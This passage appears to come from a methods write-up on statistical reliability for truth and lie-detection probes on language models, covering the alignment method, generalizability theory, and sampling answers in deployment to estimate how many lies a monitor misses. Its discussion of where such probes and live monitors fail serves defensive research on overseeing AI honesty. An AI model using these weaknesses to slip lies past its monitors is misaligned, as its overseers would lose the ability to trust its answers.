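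Asparouhov and Muthén proposed the alignment method in 2014 for this situation. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, explain how it works:

1. Fit the configural model, giving each group its own loadings λ₀ and intercepts τ₀. Temporarily set every group's latent mean to 0 and its variance to 1.
2. Consider other latent means α_g and variances ψ_g. For any choice, the loadings λ₀/√ψ_g and intercepts τ₀ − α_g·λ₀/√ψ_g fit the data exactly as well.
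3. Choose the means and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups.

The method measures similarity by adding up a loss for every difference between two groups. The loss grows roughly with the square root of the difference, so one difference of 1 adds a loss of 1, while four differences of 0.25 add a loss of 2. The method therefore tends to select a solution with a few large differences and many tiny ones.

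Suppose five statements have loadings of 1 in two contexts. One statement's average reading is 2 higher in the second context, and the other four are unchanged. Setting the change in the latent mean to 0 gives a loss of √2, or about 1.4. Setting it to 2 makes the four stable statements the exceptions and gives a loss of about 5.7. The method selects the lower loss, so it estimates no change in the latent mean and identifies the one shifted statement.

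The same method gives the wrong answer if a long conversation raises the readings of four statements by 2 for reasons unrelated to belief. It will then estimate that belief rose by 2 and flag the stable statement as faulty. Muthén and Asparouhov warn about this case, in which most indicators share the same bias. Only known anchors protect against this error, because the readings alone don't show which group of statements has changed.

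Their main example is a 17-item civic knowledge test given in 14 countries in 1999 and 2009. They treated each country in each year as a separate group and rejected both metric and scalar invariance. After alignment, 33% of the thresholds (the equivalent of intercepts for right-or-wrong items) and 11% of the loadings still differed, an average of 22%. As a rough rule, they consider the results trustworthy up to 25%. Above that, they recommend simulating data from the estimated parameters and checking whether alignment recovers the known group averages. The correlation between the recovered and known averages should be at least 0.98, and in their example it was 0.996.

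*Investigating the Applicability of Alignment* is slightly more cautious. It recommends alignment when up to 20% of the parameters differ, and the ordinary multigroup model when few or none do.

Alignment also requires independent observations in each group. In the crossed design, each conversation appears at four lengths, so the researcher would need either a different set of conversations for each length or a model that accounts for the repetition. The sample must also be large. In simulations with 60 groups, the method worked well with 1,000 observations per group and at most 20% of the parameters non-invariant.

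### Generalizability theory

Alignment estimates a separate average for each context. Generalizability theory instead estimates how well a reading from one set of conditions represents readings from all the conditions the researcher would accept. It divides the variance of the scores into parts due to the statements, the contexts and their interaction.

For one reading of each statement in one context, two coefficients summarise the result:

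ranking coefficient = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sc)

absolute coefficient = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sc + σ²_c)

Here σ²_s is the variance between statements, σ²_c is the variance of the shifts that contexts apply to every statement, and σ²_sc combines changes in how statements rank across contexts with random error. If these variances were 4, 2 and 0.5, the ranking coefficient would be 0.89 and the absolute coefficient would be 0.62. Such a probe would rank statements well in most contexts but work badly with a single threshold for all contexts.

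*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the approach with simulated ratings of 120 written requests. Three language models rate each request five times under each of four versions of the instructions. Repeated ratings by the same model with the same instructions agree closely, at 0.91 to 0.94. But when the choice of model and instructions counts as a source of error, a single rating has a ranking coefficient of only 0.74 and an absolute coefficient of 0.67. Five repetitions raise the ranking coefficient to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two versions of the instructions raise it to 0.88.

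A frozen probe gives essentially the same reading every time it scores the same text, so repeated scoring can make it look reliable without showing whether its readings hold in a different conversation. A researcher can use variances estimated in a pilot study to decide whether extra computing time should go to more conversations, statements or wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes such planning for evaluations by language models, but treats it as a diagnostic aid rather than a mechanical rule because the recommendations depend on the prompts and judges in the pilot. A live monitor cannot average over contexts, because it scores each answer in only one.

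A high coefficient doesn't establish validity. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated model ratings and could detect it only by testing directly for an effect of length, not from the reliability coefficients or the agreement with human raters. With probes, a shared response to likelihood could similarly raise the coefficients. Mixing true and false statements also makes σ²_s large, so a high coefficient may show only that the probe separates the two classes, not that it measures degrees of belief.

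### What differs for turns, personas and deployment

A comparison between turns can use the same conversation at each length, which removes many differences between conversations. The sampled turns should be closer together early in the conversation, because early turns mattered most in Martorell and Bianchi's data, where a logarithmic effect of turn fit better than a linear one. A study that skipped turn 2 might mistake an early jump for gradual drift. The study also needs both errors that the model keeps and errors that it corrects, because Tran's results suggest that a probe can track whether an answer persists over turns.

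The personas a study needs to cover depend on how far its conclusion is meant to extend. If a developer will use only the assistant and two named characters, a study of those three is enough, but a claim about personas in general requires a large sample of them. Kishore's simulation shows how imprecise an estimate from a few examples can be. The estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A study of two characters would have the same weakness.

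In deployment, researchers seldom know which answers are true or honest. They can partly solve this by copying recorded conversations and adding questions with known answers. This provides labels in realistic contexts, but a sudden quiz question may shift the readings, so the threshold for ordinary answers shouldn't come from these questions. Subtracting the reading for one prefilled answer from the reading for another would cancel a shift common to both, but not a change in slope.

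Researchers need separate reference readings for the deployment format. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applied truth probes to models that had received false facts through prompts or further training. The probes gave the false facts high scores on multiple-choice questions and more moderate scores in chat transcripts. But the original model's readings for the false facts were also high in chat transcripts, so the chat result may only mean that the probes generalise less well to that format. A researcher without the original model's readings could easily have missed this.

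Some human labelling is still necessary. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a random sample of 5,000 answers will contain about five lies, far too few to estimate a detection rate. Checking only the answers that score above the threshold would show how often flagged answers are lies, but not how many lies the probe misses. A better plan is to sample from every range of scores, check more answers near and above the threshold, and weight the results by the number of answers in each range. This could still miss a few lies with very low scores, so the interval for the detection rate should be wide enough to reflect that.
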